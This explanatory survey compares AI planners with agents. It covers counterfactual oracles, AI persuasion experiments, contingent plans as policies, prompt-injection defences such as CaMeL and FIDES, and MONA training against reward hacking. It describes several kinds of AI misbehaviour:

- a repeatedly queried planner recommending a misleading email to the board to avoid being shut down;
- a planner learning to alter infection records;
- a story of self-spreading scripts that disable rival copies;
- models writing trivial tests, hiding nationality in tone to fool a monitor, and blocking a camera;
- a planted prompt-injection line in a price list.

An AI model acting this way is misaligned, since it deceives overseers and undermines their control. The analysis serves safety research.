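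The design's other drawbacks are harder to accept. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, it needs about a hundred questions for each lesson. A critic in the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that an oracle that learns this slowly might print a dangerous message by chance before it had learned anything useful. Others replied that developers could train it beforehand. Another objection in that discussion is more difficult to answer. The automatic scorer must itself resist manipulation, and people can't check the hidden answers without breaking the design.

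For a planning service, the main drawback is that a hidden plan does nothing. If the oracle's answer is an infection plan and nobody reads it, the infection rate will be the same whatever the plan contains, so the score can't separate good plans from bad ones. The hospital could use the oracle only to judge existing plans, by asking how well one would work. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The hospital would therefore sometimes have to carry out a plan without seeing the forecast for it. It also couldn't put the question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer.

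*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so nobody has to hide a real answer. This variant requires a planner with a world model that developers can edit, and language models don't come with one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers they already consider safe. A hospital could use it to choose among thirty plans that its staff had checked. To judge the oracle's choice of research project, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle based on the difference in results. This also deals with the selection problem, because the projects don't choose whether to take part.

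### How far AI advice moves people

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI advice can have a large influence on people, so a planner could gain by choosing its words to persuade them.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two investment funds that tracked the same fictional index. Because of their fees, one fund was certain to pay more, but which one depended on the amount invested. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The experimenters gave other participants an adviser whose job was to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. The table shows how many chose the better fund.

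| Adviser | Adviser promotes the better fund | Adviser promotes the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| AI chatbot from the participant's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Paid human without financial training | 80% | 49% |

When the researchers simply asked the same AI model which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. The chatbot gave bad advice because of its instructions, not a lack of ability. Participants using the bank's chatbot were warned that the bank could profit from their choice, but not told which choice would pay it. The warning made no measurable difference. This suggests that warning hospital administrators about a planner's motives may do little good.

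People often follow AI advice, but not blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of the people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who discussed hobbies. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% said they had followed it. These figures are self-reported, so they may be somewhat too high.

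AI now also persuades people better than experts do in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people argued for political positions. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues for about eight hours, moved their partners 8.3 points on a 100-point scale relative to a neutral chat. The AI systems moved theirs 4.6 points further. In another experiment, an AI system raised more money for a children's charity than professional canvassers did.

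The AI advantage came largely from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54, and an AI system limited to human length and speed did no better than coached debaters. Across the conditions, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Although a twelve-page plan isn't a conversation, it also gives a reader more claims than she can easily check.

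Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline is less reassuring for plans than for political opinions, because an administrator may sign a budget the same day she reads the report, before the effect fades.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg and Hewitt led experiments on 14,779 UK adults, described in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective way to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign. Adopting a plan is more like signing a petition, so developers who check only whether a planner changes its readers'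 opinions could miss its effect on what those readers do.

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade, so the results show what a planner could gain by choosing its words for their effect, but not that planners do so without instruction.

### Competition for appeal

A planner may become persuasive even if its developers never instruct it to persuade. Drexler extends his worry about competition for market share to advice. If success is measured by demand, the most appealing advice will win, even when it is harmful.

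The worked example shows why this could be worse than scoring by results. Suppose one company's service offers only plan A and another's offers only plan B. Scoring by results multiplies each plan's chance of adoption by its worth, which gives 50 for A and 57 for B. If only adoptions count, the scores are 50% and 95%, and a worthless plan would do as well as B if 95% of clients adopted it. Even if each company built its planner to ignore the reader's reaction, customers would still select the planner whose plans please them.

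The trial by Luettgau and colleagues gives some reason to think that appealing advice is not always valuable. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the model's advice when it had flattered them more during the conversation. Yet discussing a personal problem with the model brought no greater lasting gain in well-being than chatting about hobbies.

Drexler expected the main concern to be people using AI to deceive others for profit and power, and thought that effective countermeasures would probably also need AI-enabled communication that influences large audiences. A hospital renewing its contract with a planning service can take a simpler step. It can compare infection rates on wards randomly assigned to the service's plans with rates on other wards, and ignore how much administrators enjoyed reading the plans.

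## Executing a fixed plan compared with acting as an agent

When software carries out each plan as soon as the planner finishes it, as in Wei Dai's example of the hurried builder, the planner's computation stays the same. Any change in goal-directedness therefore has to come from how the software runs the plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, places the important difference in this connection between deliberation and execution and in the authority people give the system.

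### Open and closed loops

In open-loop execution, software carries out steps that the planner fixed in advance, regardless of the results. A garden sprinkler on a timer, for example, waters the lawn even when it is raining. In closed-loop execution, the system chooses each step after observing the results of earlier steps, as a gardener does when she checks the soil before watering.

Suppose software runs the hospital's infection plan open-loop. It orders the new disinfectant in week one, emails the checklist to the ward managers in week two and books the training in week three. If a purchasing clerk cancels the order, the software still books training for a product that never arrives. The connected system works closed-loop, so it would detect the missing delivery and might order again, perhaps through a different account. This makes it more useful but harder to stop. The open-loop software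 isn't goal-directed by the behavioural test, which checks whether a system returns to the same target when something blocks its way.

A system that executes a fixed plan without feedback (open-loop execution) cannot react to interference, but the planner can partly make up for this by anticipating obstacles. For example, if the plan orders disinfectant from two suppliers on the same day, the hospital still gets its delivery when the clerk cancels one order.

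### Conformant and contingent plans

A fixed plan can cope with uncertainty. In the delivery problem, suppose the dispatcher wants the disinfectant at the hospital, along with any blood that is in the van, but the planner has no information about whether the van is empty. If unloading an empty van does nothing, the six-step plan that delivers both boxes works whether or not the van is empty. Researchers call a single sequence that reaches the goal in every possible case a conformant plan.

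A contingent plan has branches for the different things the executor may observe. If the driver looks in the van first, the plan can use the six steps when there is blood and only three when the van is empty.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, drew a similar line for language models that use tools such as email and calendars. They call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the tools return. Let D be the possible contents of the user's files and accounts, and let S(d) be the set of sequences that solve the task when the contents are d. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to every S(d):

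⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

Forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague meets this definition, because the calls are the same whatever the emails contain. Checking those emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one does not, because the second call depends on what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues classify only 20 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks, as depending on data in this way. The share was over 40% for banking and workplace chat, and 10% or less for the other two kinds of task.

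### Why a complete plan is a policy

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every history of observations it might have. If the observations so far are o₁ to oₜ₋₁, the next action is

aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ₋₁).

A contingent plan is a tree. The executor performs the action at the top, follows the branch that matches what it observes, and repeats from there. Each point in the tree corresponds to one history, so reading off the action at each point gives a policy, and writing out a policy's action after each history gives a tree. If the tree has a branch for every possible observation, a simple program that follows it will act exactly as the agent would have. A conformant plan is the special case in which the policy ignores the observations.

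Once a machine runs the plan, a system isn't safer merely because it outputs plans instead of actions. A complete infection plan would include a branch for the clerk cancelling the order and another for the hospital's board suspending the software's account. If the agent would have evaded the suspension, the plan will include steps to evade it. But the head of infection control could look up that branch before anyone ran the plan, whereas an agent might not compute its response until the board suspended the account.

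She could do this only if the tree were small enough to write down. If each of ten steps can produce any of ten observations, the tree has ten billion paths, and a planner that wrote out a thousand paths a second would need almost four months to finish. Any one run follows a single path, so an agent that chooses as it goes makes only ten decisions.

Planners can often shrink the tree by merging branches. If only the present situation matters, and not how it came about, a plan covering ten possible situations at each of ten steps needs a table of only 100 entries. The hospital's plan merges much more, since its month-four review checks only whether the intensive care unit has improved. But the planner can merge branches safely only if it can work out beforehand which differences will matter.

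### Soares's argument from size

Soares claims that an oracle facing a hard enough task can only fail, write a reasoner into its plan or recommend one step at a time, because a plan covering every possible sequence of events would be too large. He gives the example of chess, where nobody can write down before a game what to play against every sequence of replies, so a chess program has to keep calculating after each move.

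A scientist who gets a surprising result may have to rethink how she describes the whole problem. Besides writing out the tree, a planner that tried to cover every surprise would have to do that rethinking for every result that might occur, not just the one that does.

Soares also answers the suggestion that an oracle could write a safe reasoner into its plan. People don't know how to design a reasoner with clear and known goals, and he expects some more active learning system to produce a very capable mind before any oracle can design such a reasoner. The plan would then include an instruction to run that other system, whose goals might be hard to identify or to separate from the rest of the system.

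Some of Soares's readers questioned the chess example. One wondered whether a perfect book might let a beginner beat the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen by steering the game into lines where his replies are almost forced. Another calculated that a line of forty moves, each 98% predictable, has about a 45% chance of going as planned. Both agreed that Carlsen could escape by playing a few unusual moves if he suspected his opponent had prepared.

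The exchange suggests that a plan needs far more branches when somebody is trying to defeat it. The hospital's suppliers may raise their prices, but they aren't looking for gaps in the plan, so a few branches cover most of what will happen. Opponents of a plan to seize power would look for those gaps. Soares's argument is therefore stronger for the plans people fear most than for ordinary ones.

### Asking again at every step

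Soares's argument implies that something has to reason while a hard plan is running, but it's less clear that the reasoner needs a standing goal. A commenter who sided with Paul Christiano in the dispute over whether long tasks require wanting suggested that people could ask the reasoner, at each point, which action would now do most for X. To the commenter, asking many times as events unfold didn't seem very different from asking once. The system might want nothing beyond giving a good answer each time.

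The commenter compared this to corporations, which often reach long-run goals that none of their parts are aiming at. Someone replied that a corporation does depend on what people want, because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses.

Suppose a program repeatedly sends a per-request planner the goal and the observations so far, then carries out the action it returns. The planner itself needs no memory or standing goal, and anyone who edits the goal in the program redirects all later actions. But the goal persists between requests because the program stores it.

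The wording of the repeated question also matters. Suppose the program asks each time for the action that will prevent the most infections this year. If it runs all year, it will prevent 30 infections, but there is a 50% chance that the board will switch it off halfway through, in which case it will prevent only 15. It can expect to prevent 22.5. Now suppose that one available action is a misleading email to the board that cuts the chance of a shutdown to 10%, at the cost of one infection that the program could otherwise have prevented. With the email, the expected number is

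0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 15 − 1 = 27.5.

A planner that scores answers only by infections prevented will recommend the email. The planner has no goal of its own, and it would no longer consider infections if the next request were about the cleaning bill. Yet the program and the planner together resist being switched off, as Bostrom's argument predicts for an agent with a standing goal. If the program requested only the action that would prevent the most infections in the next week, nothing in the planner's scoring would favor the email.

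A planner that is queried repeatedly therefore stays easy to redirect, as Christiano's side argues, but only while people can still access the program that queries it. One of the planner's earlier answers may have made that access harder.

### A plan maker and a plan executor

In a related reply under his summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah imagined dividing a long task between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan executor, which takes a partly completed plan and carries out the next step. Each job is bounded, so both systems could count as services. Together they would be generally intelligent, but Shah argued that the pair would have no convergent instrumental subgoals. He asked where any long-term optimisation would come from if neither part did any.

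Dai answered with the cancer plan, and Shah conceded that the subgoals could appear in the plan. Whether the planner and executor together have any other subgoals depends on the executor. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, describes executors that range from a simple loop calling ready-made functions to a complete agent that receives each step as an objective. The table shows how several arrangements might respond if the hospital's new disinfectant were out of stock.

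| Executor | Response when the disinfectant is out of stock | What determines the response |
|---|---|---|
| Loop that calls a ready-made function for each step | Reports an error or goes on to the next step | The planner, in advance |
| Program with branches | Orders an alternative, if the plan includes one | The planner, in advance |
| Small language model that matches each step to a tool | May order the nearest match in the catalogue | The small model, within one step |
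| Agent that receives each step as an objective | Looks for other suppliers, emails them or borrows stock | The agent, within one step |
| Executor with automatic replanning | Sends the result back and receives a new plan | The planner, repeatedly |

Shah's claim is safe for the simple loop, which can protect itself only in ways the plan already includes. It's much weaker for an agent given the objective "get the new disinfectant onto every ward by Friday". That goal lapses on Friday, but until then the agent has the same reasons as any other to get around people who stand in its way. With automatic replanning, the planner and executor together form the repeated-asking program again, and the period the planner's question covers matters more than how long the planner thinks.

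### A text predictor whose answer is a program

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story by the online writer Veedrac, imagines an agent arising from a system that nobody would call an agent. The system only predicts text. It has better intuition than any human, but it keeps no memory between runs, and each run allows the equivalent of only about ten seconds of coherent thought. Its builders have checked that it has no hidden goals.

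A user asks an AI planning service how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it returns a short script. The script prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code comes back. The user reads and understands the script, and decides not to run it.

Veedrac then considers other outcomes. The script might have crashed or placed a dozen pointless orders. But one of the many copies of the model might have inferred from its instructions that it was part of a larger, poorly coordinated system, and suggested improvements. In that case, later copies improve on those suggestions, and the programs spread to other machines that the user's computer can reach. One group of programs starts keeping a shared record of its results, works much better than the others and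 shuts them down. The result is a powerful system for getting paperclips, although the model at its centre is no smarter than before and never wanted paperclips.

The script is a small example of the kind of plan Soares describes, one that runs a reasoner. Here the reasoner is the oracle itself, so the script needs only a few lines, and the model does the rest of the reasoning once the script is running. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from systems that are very good at finding answers that work, and that such systems will propose agents because agents work well.

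A critic on the forum complained that the story presents a high-level intuition as an argument. The critic objected in particular to the idea that agency is independent of optimisation power, which is false on any reasonable definition of the two. The story supports this objection. The model's separate answers never improve, and the search for paperclips becomes powerful only because the script lets the model act, observe the results and build on them. This loop adds much of the power, so agency and optimisation power can't be independent.

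A system with no standing goal can still return a plan for building an agent, simply because an agent would be a good way to do what the user asked. What happens after that is speculative, and it begins only because somebody runs code that they could have read and rejected, as the user in the main story does.

### Planning before reading

Fixing the plan in advance can also protect a system from prompt injection, an attack in which someone tries to redirect an AI agent by planting text in the emails, web pages or price lists it reads. For example, a supplier might hide a line in its price list telling AI systems to buy everything from that supplier. A system that chooses its next step after reading the list may obey, but one that has already fixed its steps can't add an order because of something it reads.

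CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies this idea to agents that use tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that one language model receives only trusted information (the user's request and descriptions of the tools) and writes a Python program. A separate model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text whenever the program needs a summary or a fact from it. Other software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can block calls that break a security rule. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch.

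Such a program is a contingent plan, which is in effect a policy. CaMeL's behaviour can therefore depend on what the tools return, so it isn't open-loop. It provides protection by fixing the possible actions before the system processes anything untrusted, much as the delivery planner's closed list of actions keeps it harmless.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. When each agent used CaMeL, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent had passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. A version of CaMeL that keeps instructions and data separate between agents stopped those too. GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, resisted every attack without either defence, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that better attacks might have worked.

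The protection makes the system less flexible. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One reason is that the planning model has to write code to process each tool's output before seeing that output, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

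Costa and colleagues measured the same trade-off in AgentDojo by varying how much of the tools' output reached the planning model, GPT-4o. In their strictest design, the model receives only labels for the results, such as "the emails from step one", and can pass a label to another tool without reading the results. Their own system, FIDES, also lets the planning model query an isolated model about hidden text or, if necessary, read it directly. The table gives results without security rules that block risky calls.

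| What reaches the planning model | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Labels, with some reading (FIDES) | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| Labels only | 48% | 43% | 57% | 38% | 0 |

The model that received only labels had to choose its steps without seeing the results, so it was in effect writing a conformant plan. It couldn't do tasks that depend on what the data contains, and it also failed at some that don't. When Costa and colleagues turned the security rules on, no attack succeeded against any of the three designs. The ordinary agent's completion rate fell to 38% or less on everything except travel, while FIDES completed between 41% and 59%.

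### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

Planning in advance is harder when using a computer through its screen, because pop-ups, page layouts and open windows can differ every time. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a language model write an entire branching plan before any system looked at the screen. At each point, the plan calls a separate model to describe the screen, checks the description for an expected condition, such as a visible cookie notice, and follows the matching branch.

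The resulting plans were contingent and long, averaging 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Each run used only about half of its plan. The full version solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, while an earlier version, whose instructions didn't ask for this checking, solved 11.

An ordinary agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looked at the screen before every action, solved 109 of the automatically checkable tasks. With plans written in advance and the same model reading the screen, the system solved 31 of those 109 tasks on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. The 57% figure assumes that someone can recognise which of the five plans worked. Results depended mainly on which model wrote the plans, and weaker planners left out branches for unexpected screens.

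Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, which calls the planning model again at every step. It solved about as many tasks, but it added 29.6 times the ordinary agent's tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 1.88 times for plans written in one go. With either method, an attacker could still push the system into the wrong branch by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

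These designs protect the plan from outsiders, but the software will still carry out a harmful plan. Foerster and colleagues point out that people can inspect an explicit plan before it runs. This is an advantage over an agent that decides as it goes, but few people will check forty branches for a task as small as changing a font size.

### Fixed plans and step-by-step choices compared

The drawbacks of planning ahead depend on how unpredictable the environment is. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, orders planning strategies by increasing uncertainty, from planning everything first to planning one step at a time and beyond.

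Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared these two strategies on questions that require several lookups in databases or Wikipedia. One system chose each lookup after seeing the results of the previous ones. The other wrote out all its lookups first and revised them only when one failed. Both systems can end up using the same information, but the second usually doesn't consult the planning model again until something goes wrong.

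Across four language models, planning everything first and planning step by step were about equally accurate in most cases, but planning first generally used a third to half as many tokens. Step-by-step planning sometimes did worse because the model got stuck. On one set of database questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered 85% correctly when it planned first and 69% when it planned step by step. It repeated an identical call on 29% of the questions when planning step by step, compared with 2% when planning first. Qwen3 did better step by step on multi-part Wikipedia questions, answering 62% correctly compared with 52% when it planned first. These tasks only involve looking things up, so the system's actions don't make its plan out of date. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to keep its advantage in tasks that require exploration.

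In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly small open-weight models on tasks that do change the environment. ALFWorld simulates household chores, Mind2Web and WebArena involve websites, and SWE-bench Verified involves repairing real software. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over the three models.

| Benchmark | Fixed plan, never revised | Plan revised after each step | No plan, one action at a time |
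|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 54% | 62% | 36% |
| Mind2Web | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 31% | 27% | 23% |
| WebArena | 34% | 36% | 37% |

No method did best in every case, and models differed in ways the averages don't show. In software repair, for example, DeepSeek-V4 did slightly better when it revised its plan, while Gemma 4 did clearly better when it didn't. A fixed plan was much less of a handicap than the chess example suggests, though the tasks were much shorter than the projects Soares had in mind.

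Oota and colleagues also gave a plan to an agent that otherwise worked one action at a time, and checked whether it completed the steps in order. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, the agent did so in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. In ALFWorld, the rate was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps, but 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven. The measurements are rough, since two people who judged a sample of the runs agreed with each other only modestly.

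Suppose the head of infection control at a hospital that relies on approving plans approves a twelve-page plan, then gives it to an agent that can change the plan as it acts. The agent may skip or reorder the steps she read. Her approval limits what happens only if the software that runs the plan enforces the version she approved.

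## Grading plans by results or by judgement in advance

Software that enforces the approved version of a plan limits what the plan can do, but it doesn't affect what the planner has learned to write, which depends on how developers graded its plans during training. Under outcome grading, developers wait until somebody has carried out a plan and score the results. Under advance evaluation, a judge scores the plan before anyone carries it out. The planner only writes documents in either case, but outcome grading can teach it to write whatever leads to higher-scoring results.

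### What each method reinforces

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high reward arrived. Let q be the request, p the plan, and o what happens after the planner delivers the plan. If u_q scores outcomes by the standard in the request, outcome grading gives the planner the reward

R = u_q(o),

while advance evaluation gives it

R = J(q, p),

where J is the judge's score. Many people stand between p and o, including the managers who read the plan, the nurses who follow it and the clerks who count the infections. Outcome grading rewards any feature of the text that leads these people to produce a better score. What they do later can't change J.

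Suppose a developer trains the hospital's planner on requests from hundreds of hospitals and grades each plan by the recorded infection rate a year later. A few plans include a new form, on which wards record an infection only after two positive laboratory tests. Recorded rates fall at those hospitals, so training makes the planner more likely to recommend the form. At first the planner needn't understand why the form works. But a planner that can predict which forms will lower the count gets higher grades than one that recommends them by chance, so further training makes the planner better at predicting this and more likely to use its predictions. It has then learned to aim at changing the hospital's records through the people who read its plans, although nobody gave it access to the records.

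When plans are judged in advance, the form gets credit only if the judge likes it. An infection specialist might see that it would hide real infections, or she might like it because two tests sound more rigorous than one.

Whether outcome grading pushes a planner towards a standing goal depends partly on how much each grade covers. In the earlier example, plan X prevents ten infections on the surgical ward, while plan Y prevents eight there and prompts a later request whose plan prevents five on the maternity ward. If the developer grades each plan by its own ward, X scores higher. If the developer grades the planner by the hospital's total for the year, Y scores 13 and X scores 10, so the planner learns in training to steer its clients' next requests.

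### Keeping later results out of the reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that keeps later results out of the reward. It targets reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, particularly when an early step sets up an undeserved reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it. When a model in situation sᵢ chooses an action aᵢ, training favours the action with the highest expected value of

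r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the last step. Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces this sum with

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where r_I is the reward that the step earns at once and r_A is a judge's estimate of how much the step will help later. The optimisation is short-sighted because it ignores what actually happens next. The model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look useful to the judge.

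Farquhar and colleagues proved that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present situation and reward. The present reward includes the judge's approval, so MONA does nothing to stop a model from misleading the judge.

### Weak tests and honest tests

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and a checker scores the program by the share of tests it passes. If the model writes weak tests, such as ten that all expect the same answer, a one-line program passes them all and scores 1.0. If it writes tests that cover the hard cases, its program passes 60% of them and scores 0.6.

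If the tests themselves get no score and γ is 1, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step the full reward that the program later receives. Weak tests lead to a reward of 1.0 and honest tests to 0.6, so the model learns to write weak tests. Now suppose a judge reads the tests before the model writes the program, and scores weak tests 0.2 and honest tests 1.0. If training passes no later reward back to the test-writing step, the model learns to write honest tests.

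In this case, the judge's approval would have been enough to make honest tests earn more than weak ones without MONA. If ordinary reinforcement learning had added her approval to the later reward, weak tests would have earned 1.2 in total and honest tests 1.6. MONA makes a difference when the judge is less perceptive.

| Approval for weak tests | Approval for honest tests | Ordinary training (approval plus later reward) | MONA (approval only) |
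|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 against 1.6, so it teaches honest tests | Teaches honest tests |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 against 1.6, so it teaches weak tests | Teaches honest tests |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 against 1.6, so it teaches weak tests | Favours neither |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 against 1.5, so it teaches weak tests | Teaches weak tests |

Ordinary training teaches honest tests only if the judge marks weak ones down by more than 0.4, the reward that cheating earns later. Under MONA, any consistent penalty for weak tests is enough. A judge who can't see the problem does no harm under MONA, because the model gains nothing by learning to cheat. A judge who prefers weak tests, perhaps because they are shorter and tidier, will teach the model to write them under either method.

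### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this example on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, and scored both training methods the same way. Another language model checked whether each test was valid and correct but not how much of the problem the tests covered, which makes the setup close to the third row of the table. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. The model scored highly on its own tests but badly on good tests it had never seen. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

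In their second environment, the model first rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so a model that covertly conveyed nationality in the rewrite would score better.

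Ordinary training produced a model that signalled the applicant's nationality through the tone of its rewrites. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The rewrite described her finances favourably when the application said she was Welsh, but stressed how little she had left over when an otherwise identical application said she was English. The monitor found nothing to penalise. This model's score fell sharply when the researchers swapped nationalities but kept the correct decisions the same. The score of the model trained with MONA didn't change, and it was about as high as a model can get without using nationality.

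In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still left nationality out and hid it in the tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began. The experiment therefore shows that training on results can teach a model to encode information covertly, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the concealment.

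The last environment was a small grid on which a simple program, not a language model, had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each move took off 0.01, so pushing in a second box raised the score if it took fewer than 100 extra moves. When training took enough later moves into account, the program learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended. Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval scores, which made the program more likely to fail at the task. Letting training count a few later moves restored its performance, and even with large errors they could find a setting that worked well without any cheating.

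These are simple tests of a general idea. Only two of them used a language model, each had only two steps, and the researchers told the coding model that it was a bad programmer to leave training something to improve. Still, the comparison is clean because the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

### A whole plan as one step

MONA protects only against hacks that need more than one step. In the coding environment, a model could still cheat within its second step by writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step the largest unit the judge can evaluate accurately.

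A twelve-page infection plan may be much larger than that. If the planner delivers it all at once, the whole plan is one step, and a plan with a harmful scheme on page nine earns full approval if the judge misses the scheme. Under MONA, the planner would still get no credit for anything the plan causes after the judge has scored it, such as the effect of the two-test form on the hospital's records. The developer could shrink the step by having the planner submit one measure at a time, with a judge scoring each before the planner writes the next. The judge would have less to read at once, but she may then miss a scheme spread across several harmless-looking measures. MONA removes any reward for setting up such a scheme in advance, but the planner might have learned to do it elsewhere, for example by imitating people in its training text.

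### Judges who look at results

The protection also depends on how the judge forms an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval scores, ranging from the safest to one that is ordinary reinforcement learning. The table applies their list to the infection plan.

| How the judge scores a proposed measure | What can still earn an undeserved reward |
|---|---|
| Imagines carrying out the rest of the plan herself | Measures that mislead her, though she also undervalues good ones that she couldn't carry out |
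| Predicts how useful the measure will be if the planner continues | Measures that look more useful than they are |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a betting market on next year's rate | Tricks that the forecaster foresees and she doesn't |
| Carries out the rest of the plan herself, in reality or a realistic simulation, and scores the result | Measures that nudge her into completing a trick without noticing |
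| Lets the planner carry out the rest in a simulated hospital | Any trick that works in the simulation |
| Lets the planner carry out the rest in the real hospital | Any trick that works, because this is outcome grading |

They tested one case from the middle of the list in the loan environment. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision for each rewritten application, and the approval score depended on whether that decision was correct, so the judge's approval now measured results. The training was still short-sighted, but the model again learned to hide signals of nationality in the tone of its rewrites, because the frozen copy responded to them.

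Drexler's design service scores each catheter by simulating it. The simulation contains no people to influence, so a planner trained on those scores can exploit only errors in the simulated physics. But a planner trained in a simulated hospital could learn to influence the simulated managers and clerks much as it would real ones.

### Research plans graded against rubrics

Grading plans by their outcomes is slow as well as risky. Scoring a single infection plan takes twelve months, and many plans would be bad early in training, which would harm patients. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with research plans, which take a long time to test. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, they trained a planner without running any of the experiments it proposed.

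They had a language model extract a research goal from each of thousands of published papers, together with a rubric of ten things that a good plan for that goal must include. About half of the items in their example repeat requirements stated in the goal. The others are features that the goal doesn't mention but a good plan needs. The planner was a version of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a frozen copy of the same model acted as the judge. The judge could see the rubric and the planner couldn't. For each item, the judge listed any of seven general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness or wasted effort, and counted the item only if it found none. The reward was

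R = (items satisfied / items in the rubric) − 1 if the plan breaks the format rules.

A plan that satisfies seven items out of ten earns 0.7. The same plan earns −0.3 if it exceeds the 750-word limit. Without the limit, plans grew much longer during training, because longer plans touch on more items and language models tend to give longer text higher scores.

With a rubric, a judge no more capable than the planner can still teach it something, because checking a plan against a good rubric is easier than writing a plan. Rubrics also bring real results into the training in a fairly safe way. They come from research that people had already carried out and written up, so the planner had no influence over the results.

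Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare the trained model's plans with the original model's on 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, and the comparisons took 225 hours of work in total. The table shows how often the experts preferred the trained model's plan.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
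| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. The average overall score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. In medicine and other fields, where three stronger language models judged instead of people, training improved scores by 12% to 22%.

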